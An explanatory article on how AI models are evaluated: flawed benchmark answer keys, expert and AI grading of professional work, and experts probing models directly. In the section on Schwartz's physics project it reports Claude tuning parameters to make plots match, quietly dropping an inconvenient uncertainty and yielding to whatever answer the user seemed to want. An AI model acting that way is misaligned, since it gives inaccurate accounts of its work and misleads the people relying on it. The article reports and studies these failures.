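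In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 public questions. They work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Experts checked each question, and the team also compared the answer keys with answers from several AI models. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and reviewers at Alibaba made the final decisions. The team approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain.

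More than 668 answers may have been right, since a question could need revision merely because its worked solution skipped a step, which doesn't affect a model's score. The scores allow a better estimate of how many questions needed a new wording or key. For most models, correcting the test raised the overall score by about 26% as much as it raised the score on those questions, so they must make up about a quarter of the test.

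| | Whole test, before | Whole test, after | Revised wording or key, before | Revised wording or key, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemini's lead | 7.1 | 4.9 | 4.6 | −3.6 |

The simple formula predicts that Gemini's lead would grow after the corrections, but the lead shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The more general formula accounts for this, because Gemini led by 4.6 points on the faulty questions before the repairs and GPT-5.2 led by 3.6 on them afterward. The original errors may have hurt GPT-5.2 more, or the repairs may have favored it, because the team used AI models' answers to help make them. Either way, multiplying an old gap by a correction factor can't replace testing the models again on better questions.

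### Passes that a model didn't earn

Faulty tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model must fix a problem in real software, and hidden automatic tests grade the fix. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

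At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, even though three experts had reviewed every task when OpenAI created the set in 2024. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

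These figures imply about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set. If they were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning referred to a parameter that the hidden tests required, drawing on knowledge of a later version of the software. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A higher score could therefore simply reflect contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

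OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Since the best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. An audit of only the tasks that models fail would miss many of these cases.

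### How to audit a test

AI models can help find wrong keys with little effort. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models. They checked 69 questions where the models' shared answer conflicted with the key, and found 63 wrong keys. This is a good way to find questions to repair, but it can't show how many errors remain, because it misses any wrong key that the models agree with.

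To estimate the error rate and compare two models fairly, testers need a random sample that includes passes:

1. Sort the questions into four groups: both models passed, only A passed, only B passed, and both failed. Draw a random sample from each group.
2. Give each sampled question to two specialists in its subfield, without the key, the models' answers or the marks. Ask them to solve it and write down any assumption they had to add. Subject knowledge is essential here, since Hu and Deng found that 78% of the defects that lowered SciCode scores required specialized physics or mathematics to detect.
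3. Show the specialists the key and the two models' answers, without the models' names. For each answer, they decide whether it is right, whether the grader marked it correctly, and whether the question and key are sound. A third specialist settles disagreements.
4. Repair a defective question, or drop it for both models, regardless of which one passed it.
5. Test both models again on the same repaired questions with the same grader, and publish the changes so that others can check them.

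Each group's result must count in proportion to the group's size in the full test. Suppose a model passed 600 of 1,000 questions and failed 400, and specialists check 100 answers from each group. They find that 5 of the passed answers were wrong and 40 of the failed answers were right. The best estimate of the model's true score is then 95% of 600 plus 40% of 400, which is 730 questions, or 73%. Checking only the failures would have given 76%.

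With samples of this size, the margin of error on the 73% is still about five points in each direction. Testers who need to know whether a smaller gap between two models is real should have more answers checked, especially on questions that one model passed and the other failed.

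## Having experts grade professional work

Very different legal memos can all be good, and a memo can get every fact right and still be useless to the client. An answer key can't account for this, so specialists have to judge the work itself. They either pick the better of two pieces without knowing who made them, or mark each piece against a rubric.

### Blind comparison and rubric marking

In a blind comparison, the organizers give the same assignment and files to two models, or to a model and a human professional. They remove the names from the finished work and shuffle the order. A specialist in the field reads the assignment, studies both submissions, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The organizers then report the share of wins or convert the wins into ratings, as Arena does with users' votes.

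This method doesn't require anyone to define good work in advance, so a specialist can penalize a fault that nobody thought to list, such as a tone that would offend the client. The test can also stay difficult as models improve, because the organizers can replace a beaten opponent with a stronger one. But, as with users' votes, the winning work may still be unusable.

In rubric marking, a specialist who knows the task lists what a good answer must contain. Each criterion is narrow enough to mark yes or no, and more important criteria are worth more points. Graders then mark each answer separately, and its score is the points earned divided by the points available.

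Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Xpertbench*, publish a rubric for a report that compares two American defense companies, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Six of its twelve criteria are enough to mark two short answers, invented here:

- **Answer A:** "Lockheed's book-to-bill ratio was 1.16 and Northrop's was 1.14. Lockheed converted 90% of its earnings into free cash flow, and Northrop converted 102%."
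- **Answer B:** "Both companies had book-to-bill ratios above 1, so they won more new orders than they booked in sales. Northrop also turned more of its profit into cash, because it managed its working capital better."

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed's book-to-bill ratio is about 1.16 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Northrop's book-to-bill ratio is about 1.14 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
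| Explains what a ratio above 1 means | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lockheed's cash conversion is about 90% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Northrop's cash conversion is about 102% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Links Northrop's better conversion to working capital | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **51** | **34 (67%)** | **17 (33%)** |

The table shows what each answer lacks, and two graders who disagree can find the criterion they scored differently. In a blind comparison, a manager who wanted to know what the figures meant might still choose Answer B.

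A rubric also covers only what its writer foresaw. If Answer A wrongly added that Lockheed, rather than Northrop, builds the B-21 bomber, it would still score 67%.

Some tests give credit only when an answer meets every criterion, so both answers would score zero. GDP.pdf works this way, with an average of about 13 criteria per task. GPT-6 Astra scored only 33.2% on it, but a model that met 92% of the individual criteria would get about that score if its misses were independent. All-pass scoring suits work in which one omission can ruin the whole, but it doesn't distinguish a nearly complete answer from a hopeless one.

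### GDPval

The best-known test to use blind comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. The occupations, which range from software developers to audio and video technicians, were chosen for their high total wages and mostly digital work.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a finished example. In one task, a technician for a touring band must draw a one-page stage plan showing five musicians' microphones, monitors and numbered connections. At least three people reviewed each task. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

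The team had specialists grade work on 220 of the tasks. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three specialists from the occupation compared each attempt with the human professional's work. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Its strength was appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Other specialists re-examined the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. They rated its work catastrophic in about 3% of them and bad in another 26%, but preferred it to the professional's in 23%. In most of the rest, its work was usable but weaker than the professional's.

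A model's win rate can be much higher than the share of time it saves. An average task took a professional 404 minutes, and checking a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. If a professional checks GPT-5's attempt and does the whole task by hand whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is 109 + 0.61 × 404 minutes, plus a few minutes for the model, or about 360 minutes. That saves 11% of the professional's time, although GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professional.

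The assignments were also clearer than most real ones. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out where to find data and how to present it. The blinding was also imperfect because Grok's responses sometimes included its name.

#### Newer models, graded by AI

The specialists graded no models released after 2025. Artificial Analysis tests newer models with GDPval-AA, an AI-graded version that uses the same 220 tasks. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the differences among these three are too small to rank them. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the firm's overall index, was sixth with 1830.

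The gap between these models and human professionals is harder to judge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in June, it set human performance at 1000. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* gives Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1818 on that scale. Under the usual rating formula, a model with that rating would beat the professional's work about 99% of the time. Nine months earlier, the best model had won or tied fewer than half of its comparisons with professionals' work.

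Models improved in those months, but the graders also changed from specialists to AI models, which may favor work resembling their own. Specialists would have to grade the new models' work to show how much of the jump comes from better models. The November ratings can't show this, because Artificial Analysis now anchors the scale to one DeepSeek model, set at 1600, instead of to human work.

### EuroExec

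A more recent test did have specialists grade everything. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 people with European business experience, who wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. In one question, the head of a German grocery chain must choose between three ways of expanding into Italy without taking on too much debt. Each question's author also wrote a checklist of five to ten criteria for a good answer.

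Six models answered every question without tools. Two specialists in the field graded each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They checked each answer against the checklist, rated five general qualities, such as reasoning and communication, from 1 to 5, and ranked all the answers. A model "solved" a question if its answer met at least 60% of the checklist and had an average rating of at least 3. For 33 questions, the graders also received an answer by a human expert, mixed in with the others.

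| | Solved, all 413 | Solved, the 33 | Checklist met, the 33 | Average rating, the 33 | Ranked first, the 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 46.6% | 3.62 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 3.50 | 4.5% |
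| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.8% | 3.16 | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 | 1.5% |

The order of the models is well supported. Across all 413 questions, the models ranked in the same order by checklist, rating and average rank, and each model's lead in the ratings over the next was far larger than chance would explain. The ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient ranked the models in much the same order as everyone else, though the harshest hardly distinguished Fable 5 from GPT-5.5. On the hardest questions, Fable 5 fell to second place.

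The solve rate exaggerates some gaps between models. On the full set, Fable 5 met 61.9% of the checklist items and Opus 4.8 met 51.5%, a difference of about 10 points. Their solve rates differ by 23 points because the pass mark of 60% lies between those averages, so a small improvement in the share of items met turns many failures into passes.

The gap between the models and the human expert is less certain. Arnal and colleagues compare the human's 92.4% with Fable 5's 56.9%, but the two scores come from different sets of questions. On the same 33 questions, the gap is 53 points. But that comparison is unfair to the models because the human answers came from the people who had written the questions and checklists, and they were unlikely to miss many of their own criteria.

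The ratings depend less on the checklist, and the human led Fable 5 by only 0.29 points out of 5 on them. Yet the graders ranked the human answer first in 74% of cases, a strong result against six other answers. The checklist they had just filled in may have influenced them. One can reasonably conclude that the experts' answers were better, but not that the models were 53 points behind a typical executive. A fair measurement would need a different expert to answer each question without having seen the checklist.

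### Why a profile by field is useful

XpertBench, from ByteDance, applies rubrics to a wider range of professions. It has 1,346 tasks in seven fields, and most tasks have 15 to 40 weighted criteria. The researchers compared models on a subset of 245 tasks and published separate scores for five fields:

| | Overall | Finance | Law | Education | Engineering and applied science | Humanities and social science |
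|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 73.3% | 65.5% | 58.0% | 49.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 84.7% | 64.8% | 59.3% | 42.8% | 80.6% |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 64.5% | 73.8% | 65.1% | 55.4% | 44.9% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 62.4% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 37.3% | 69.0% |

Opus and GPT-5.4 are 1.4 points apart overall, which suggests that it hardly matters which of them a buyer chooses. But GPT-5.4 leads by 11.4 points in finance, and Opus leads by 6.7 in engineering. A company that does both kinds of work should weight the scores by its own mix. With a share f of its work in finance and the rest in engineering, GPT-5.4 comes out ahead if

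11.4 × f > 6.7 × (1 − f)

which is true when finance makes up more than about 37% of the work. The overall score has a mix built in as well, but it is the mix the test's designers chose.

The same applies to indexes that combine several tests. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 on Artificial Analysis' index, with category scores ranging from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work.

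A profile is less precise than an overall score because each field's score rests on fewer tasks. If the 245 tasks follow the proportions of the full set, finance and law have only about 40 each. Suppose two models' scores on the same task typically differ by 25 points in one direction or the other. The average difference over 40 tasks then has a standard error of about 25/√40, or 4 points. GPT-5.4's lead in finance is nearly three times that size. Opus's lead in law, 0.5 points over Doubao and 0.7 over GPT-5.4, could easily be chance, but readers can't tell that from a table that names a winner in each field.

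Tests in the same field can also involve different work. Finance was GPT-5.4's best field on XpertBench, but Arnal and colleagues found on EuroExec that its successor, GPT-5.5, was unusually weak in finance compared with its performance in other fields. XpertBench's published finance task is largely about finding figures in annual reports and calculating ratios from them, while EuroExec's questions center on making a recommendation. A bank should look at the tasks before relying on either result.

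### Legal work

The top three models on XpertBench's law tasks scored about 65%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54%. One task is about a company in Guangxi that raised money against its unpaid invoices. The answer must establish whether the arrangement was a loan or a sale of the invoices, and who owes what if the lender sues. Several criteria penalize specific misunderstandings, such as treating a pledge of the invoices as a transfer. The task uses Chinese law, so a model that leads on it might not lead on work for an American or British firm.

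Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, has a stricter benchmark with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. A model reads the case documents and produces memos, marked-up contracts and similar work. In the version run by Artificial Analysis, each task has 44 to 90 criteria, and three AI judges grade the work on every one.

Harvey's own studies found that when two answers were both thorough, invented facts in one were a main reason lawyers preferred the other. A task therefore scores zero if the model's work contains a serious claim that contradicts the case documents or has no basis in them, however many criteria the work meets. This prevents the problem seen with Answer A, which kept its 67% despite a false statement about a bomber. But the check doesn't cover citations of statutes or court decisions, so a model could still invent a precedent without penalty.

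Each area of practice has only five tasks, so the overall result is safer to use than the result for any single area. A tax law firm that used only the tax result would be choosing a model based on five assignments.

### How often specialists agree

In GDPval, two experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, with ties counted as half-agreement. Picking winners at random would produce 50% agreement.

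Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of answer pairs on which two graders agree minus the share on which they disagree. Two graders' rankings had a τ of 0.34, meaning they agreed on about 67% of pairs. Agreement was higher on the checklist, with a τ of 0.43. Specific criteria seem to reduce disagreement, but they don't eliminate it.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that one piece of work really is better, and that each specialist independently recognizes it with probability p. Two specialists then agree with probability

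p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 71% implies a p of about 0.82. A single specialist would then be wrong about one comparison in six, while the majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. These errors mostly average out over many tasks, so EuroExec could rank the models clearly even though its graders often disagreed.

Graders like these still shrink the measured gaps between models. A model that did better work on every task would win only 82% of the time. That makes the 99% win rate implied by Fable 5's rating in June hard to compare with specialists' results, although specialists agree more when the difference in quality is obvious.

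Some disagreement among the experts is legitimate. One experienced executive may put more weight on speed and another on the risk of a strike. A third expert can decide the score, but that doesn't show which of the first two was right, so organizers should publish how often the experts disagreed along with the average score.

#### Length and polish

Specialists seem to give little extra credit for length. In EuroExec, the correlation between an answer's length and its rating was only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.5 wrote by far the longest answers and received relatively poor marks for communication. Length could still affect scores in other tests, especially where a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Artificial Analysis adjusts its HealthBench scores for length.

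Polish has a clearer effect. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 extra instructions to check its files for errors and inspect their layout before submitting them. Its PDFs no longer had the black squares that had spoiled over half of them, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from better content, but the model was the same.

Graders are right to care about presentation, since a professional can't send a client a page full of black squares. But a polished layout can make up for a wrong figure in the grade. AA-Briefcase guards against this by scoring analytical quality, presentation and rubric criteria separately before combining them. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on the benchmark with 1811 and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1796. Readers who care only about the analysis can check the analytical quality score.

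### What AI graders add

Unlike specialists, an AI grader can mark thousands of answers without tiring and grade a new model on the day of its release. Arnal and colleagues expect to lose access to their specialists, so extending EuroExec to later models would mean repeating the whole study.

AI graders can agree with specialists nearly as much as specialists agree with one another. GDPval's experimental grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with specialists 66% of the time, while specialists agreed with one another 71% of the time. In EuroExec, the AI judge DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with individual specialists more than the specialists agreed with one another, with a τ of 0.47 for the rankings.

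Arnal and colleagues call this higher agreement an artifact, because DeepSeek gave more extreme scores than people did. That explanation isn't convincing on its own, since τ depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek is more consistent, since a consistent grader will agree with each of two erratic graders more often than they agree with each other. But consistency doesn't establish good judgment, because a grader that always rewarded the same superficial feature would also be consistent.

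The extreme scores exaggerate how far apart the models are. Specialists gave Fable 5 an average rating of 4.14 and Mistral Large 3.04, a gap of 1.10 points. DeepSeek gave them 4.54 and 2.72, a gap of 1.82. It put all six models in the right order but made the gap between best and worst about 65% too large.

AI graders may also favor models from the same company. GDPval's grader, an OpenAI model, agreed with specialists less often when it judged the work of capable OpenAI models. Artificial Analysis uses panels of AI judges from three companies, which limits any one company's influence. But a panel can't correct a preference that all three judges share, such as one for AI-written prose.

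XpertBench tries to teach its grader the specialists' standards. For each task, specialists mark an answer by GPT-5 and explain every mark. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is given this example before it marks another model's answer. Its preferences matched the specialists' more often than they conflicted, by 52 percentage points, which means they agreed in 76% of cases if there were no ties. That is enough agreement to detect a gap like the one in finance, but not the one in law.

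#### Checking an AI grader against specialists

Before relying on an AI grader, testers should compare it with specialists on a sample of answers:

1. Draw the sample from every model and field, with strong and weak answers.
2. Have two specialists mark each answer without seeing the AI's marks. Their agreement with each other is the standard for the AI grader.
3. Compare the AI's marks with theirs for each model separately. A grader that is accurate on average may still be too kind to one model and too harsh on another.
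4. Make altered copies of some answers. Better formatting or a longer introduction should barely change the mark, and a wrong figure in a key place should lower it.

The sample can then correct the scores of the answers that no specialist has read:

corrected score = AI's average on all answers + (specialists' average − AI's average on the sample)

Each model needs its own correction. In EuroExec, it would be −0.40 for Fable 5 and +0.32 for Mistral Large, and applying the same correction to both would leave the exaggerated gap between them unchanged. The sample also has to include answers from new models as they appear, because a grader checked only on last year's answers may misjudge an unfamiliar style.

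### What a fair comparison costs

EuroExec's reported hours give an estimate of how long grading takes when specialists do all of it. One specialist needed about five hours to grade six answers to a question, or about 50 minutes per answer. At that rate, two specialists per question would need about 4,130 hours for all 413 questions, which matches the reported total of more than 4,000.

Most comparisons can be smaller. Arnal and colleagues calculated that 150 questions would have been more than enough to establish their order of models. Suppose a company wants to compare two models on 150 questions and include a human expert on 33 of them. EuroExec's authors don't report how long the human answers took to write, so this estimate borrows GDPval's average of 404 minutes per task:

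| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the models | 150 questions × 2 answers × 2 specialists × 50 minutes | 500 |
| Writing the human answers | 33 × 404 minutes | 222 |
| Grading the human answers | 33 × 2 specialists × 50 minutes | 55 |
| **Total** | | **777** |

GDPval's cost estimates imply about $47 an hour for review, which would make the total about $37,000. The estimates use the median wage for each occupation, which Patwardhan and colleagues think undervalues such experienced people. At $150 an hour, the comparison would cost about $117,000. Neither total includes writing the questions, which can be slow. EuroExec needed about 30 attempts per question before a weaker model stopped meeting too much of the checklist.

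Telling apart two models with closer scores than EuroExec's would cost more, since a gap half as large requires about four times as many questions. Testers can save money by having the second specialist grade only some of the answers. If the second specialist grades 50 of the 150 questions, grading the models takes 333 hours instead of 500, and testers can still measure agreement on those 50. When questions are cheap to write, it is usually better to spend the saved hours on more questions than on having every answer graded twice.

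## Experts questioning models directly

In expert probing, a specialist can ask the model why it chose one figure over another, which someone grading a finished memo can't do. The specialist can also follow up on a weak step, change one condition, plant a false premise, argue against a correct answer, or ask about unpublished work. A fixed test can include such questions too, but its writers have to guess in advance where a model will be weak.

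### Accounts by three specialists

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, questioned OpenAI's model about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers consists of all sums of two of its members, including a member added to itself, so the sumset of {0, 1, 3} is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}. Another mathematician, Mel Nathanson, had shown that sets of k numbers can have every possible sumset size even if all the numbers are below 2^k, and had asked whether smaller numbers would do. The model took 17 minutes to find a construction in which the largest number grows only as fast as k², which is the best possible rate.

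Gowers then changed the conditions. The model had no trouble when only sums of two different members were allowed. Sums of three or more members were harder, and the model built on a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. It first improved modestly on the bound that followed from Rajagopal's work. Gowers asked it to go further, and it found a far better bound, which grows like a power of k instead of exponentially. Gowers would have struggled to check this himself, so Rajagopal checked it. He called the first improvement routine and the idea behind the second "original and clever", the sort of idea he would be proud to have after a week or two of thought. Gowers judged the result to be at the level of a reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD.

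A test that stopped at the first answer would have recorded only the routine improvement. But follow-up questions can also help the model. Gowers writes that he contributed no mathematics, but he passed on Rajagopal's question about whether sets with certain properties existed, and constructing those sets was the key step. Although Rajagopal didn't know the answer, telling the model what to look for may have been a substantial hint.

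In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz used conversation mainly to find mistakes. He wanted a paper correcting the predicted shape of the spray of particles from a collision, at a point where the usual approximations break down. Every frontier model failed when he asked for the whole paper in one prompt. He then guided Claude Opus 4.5 through the work using only text instructions, and had a sound paper in two weeks instead of the usual year.

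Claude's early draft looked professional, but when Schwartz questioned a term that seemed off, Claude replied that it had been masking a problem. Further questions revealed that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match and dropped one source of uncertainty because it looked too large. The formula underlying the whole paper was also wrong, because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to confirm this error, but Claude fixed it after a short instruction. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some errors, but all three models missed terms in a few places, so agreement between models didn't guarantee a correct result.

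Schwartz also found that under pressure Claude would eventually give whatever answer he seemed to want. A model that accepts a justified correction may therefore have understood it, or it may accept any objection. An expert can only find out which by sometimes arguing against a correct answer. Anthropic published Schwartz's account, and Opus 4.5 has had several successors, so the account is more useful as a guide to questioning a model than as evidence of how good today's models are.

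Following up on weak steps in a model's answer can waste an expert's time. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested. The answer had four substantial steps. The first contained a small observation that was new to him, and the other three relied on believable claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand these claims and get the model to repair them, then gave up and found a better argument himself. In hindsight, he thinks he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

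### Planting a false premise

Peter Gostev, who works at Arena, turned one of these conversational moves into a test in *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). His BullshitBench has about 155 nonsense questions, such as how much of the variation in a team's release schedule comes from how it indents its code and how much from the length of its variable names. Claude Sonnet replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. Gemini objected too, but then called both features "strong proxy variables" for a team's engineering culture.

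An AI judge grades the answers, and Gostev read many of them himself. The latest Claude models rejected nonsense most often, while GPT and Gemini models accepted it about half the time. More reasoning sometimes led to worse results. GPT-5.4's reasoning might contain one line questioning the premise, followed by twenty paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. Gostev suspects that training rewarded models heavily for solving tasks and seldom for declining to.

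These results are from spring 2026, and every major company has since released newer models. A model that objected to every question would get a perfect score on this test, so a specialist who plants false premises should also include questions that look strange but make sense. The false premises should take knowledge of the field to notice, since a lawyer is more likely to ask about a repealed statute than about nonsense.

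### What the car-wash question says

In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that some AI models recommended walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned, which would leave the car at home. The failure is easy to remember and repeat, and people may be too quick to conclude that a model which makes it can't be trusted with anything difficult.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The same article reports that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one grade-school word problem wrong, yet three days later Gowers described the same model producing a result worthy of a PhD thesis. The word problem was something of a trick question, which people also get wrong, and Epoch AI compares such failures to human cognitive biases. They happen when a model answers too quickly, so they are weak evidence of what it can do when it works through a problem in its field.

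They do show that success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. The model apparently answers a familiar question about short distances and overlooks the purpose of the trip. A professional question can have the same structure. For example, a lawyer might ask whether to email or courier a will to a court without mentioning that the court needs the signed original. Epoch AI suspects that models would usually catch such mistakes during a larger task. Schwartz's experience gives some reason to doubt this, because Claude left a wrong formula in place until he pointed it out, although that mistake was much subtler. An expert worried about such failures could write twenty questions like the one about the will and count the errors.

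### Why these accounts don't compare models

Reports of AI's successes are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) points out that people announce AI's successes in mathematics and not its failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help or the cost. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, after trying about 4,000. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Solving more than 200 open problems is a major achievement, but a mathematician who brings a similar problem to the model should still expect it to fail. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the others needed.

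For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance, drawn from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave five models the same problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. The failures are on record this time, but only a specialist who read the attempts could rank the four models that scored zero.

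Accounts of probing are also weak as comparisons for other reasons. The expert usually knows which model is answering, and may read a vague sentence more generously if they favor that model. The models also get different questions. Schwartz coached Claude for two weeks, while GPT and Gemini mostly checked its work, so the project can't show which of the three is best at physics. Gowers and Pixton each describe work with only one model at a time.

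A single answer may also be a fluke. For One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Ethan Mollick asked several models ten times each to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but the models differed widely from one another. One rating from each would have given roughly the right impression in this case, but Mollick needed the repeated ratings to know that.

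### First Proof and CRUX

The First Proof project started as an informal exercise and became a controlled test within months. In February 2026, its organizers published ten questions from their own research, with the answers encrypted, and gave everyone a week to try AI models on them. *First Proof* (2026) encouraged participants to share complete transcripts, but nobody checked how much help the models had received. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved over half the problems, but with varying levels of autonomy.

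In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves on the next ten problems. Four AI systems each had one attempt at each problem, with no follow-up questions, and the referees knew the systems only by code names such as Ocelot and Badger. Before the test, the people who wrote the problems informally tried them on several models, and the organizers dropped two problems after the models found published results that nearly settled them.

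The referees often noticed that a solution explained its routine parts in detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes citing "standard arguments". In conversation, an expert would ask about that step, and the model might then supply the missing argument or show that it had none. The test's rules didn't allow the referees to ask such questions.

First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for a total of $36, and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. The only entrant built on a model with downloadable weights, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, solved none. Even with only ten problems, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Kimi K3 is convincing, but ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be luck. ProofCouncil's result also can't be credited to any one model, because First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists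 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its components.

CRUX, a collaboration between researchers, covers work that First Proof leaves out by evaluating AI in real settings where nobody can define success neatly or grade it automatically. It also collects earlier one-off experiments. In one, an Epoch AI researcher tried to have AI do parts of his job, such as analyzing a dataset and writing a publishable article about the results. Such studies can reveal failures that no test writer would have anticipated, but someone has to judge what went well in each one separately.

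### A protocol that keeps the conversation

First Proof made its comparison fair by giving up follow-up questions. An expert can keep them by agreeing on most of them in advance and letting an assistant handle the models:

1. Before seeing any answers, the expert writes 20 opening questions on separate topics. Each has a ladder of follow-ups that get harder or change the problem, with the expected answers.
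2. The assistant gives both models the same tools and reasoning effort. The expert receives the answers as plain text, in random order and under code names that change with every ladder, so that a bad impression of "Badger" doesn't carry over.
3. Both models get every follow-up in the same words. If a model fails one, the assistant tells it the correct result before asking the next, so that both models continue from the same point.
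4. After the last agreed question, the expert may add two more in response to the answers. Both models must get both questions.
5. The assistant runs each ladder three times in new conversations, and the expert reads all three runs before giving one verdict for the ladder.
6. The expert writes down which model did better, or that they tied, and why. The expert also guesses which model was which. Only after all 20 verdicts does the assistant reveal the names.

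The expert's guesses about which model is which help check whether the models' identities stayed hidden. If the expert is right much more than half the time, the models' style probably revealed them, and the verdicts are less trustworthy. The assistant should keep every transcript, including dull conversations in which both models did well.

Running 20 ladders three times on each of two models produces 120 conversations. At 15 minutes each, the expert needs 30 hours to read them, far less than the hundreds of hours specialists need to grade long professional work.

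#### A ladder in additive combinatorics

As a small example from Gowers's subject, let A be a set of three different whole numbers, and let 3A be the set of all sums of three members of A, where a member may appear more than once in a sum.

| Purpose | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | How many members can the sumset of A have? | 5, as with {0, 1, 2}, or 6, as with {0, 1, 3}. |
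| Plant a false premise | Every size between the smallest and the largest is possible for 3A too. Which A gives a 3A with 8 members? | None does. 3A can have only 7, 9 or 10 members. |
| Follow a weak step | Why is 8 impossible? | Shifting A or dividing out a common factor doesn't change the size of 3A, so take A = {0, a, b}, where a is less than b and they share no factor. Two different combinations give the same sum only if b is 2 or 3. Then 3A has 7 or 9 members, and otherwise it has 10. |
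| Press against a correct answer | For {0, 1, 3}, the sums run from 0 to 7. Isn't that 8 members? | No. 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 is also a sum, so there are 9. |
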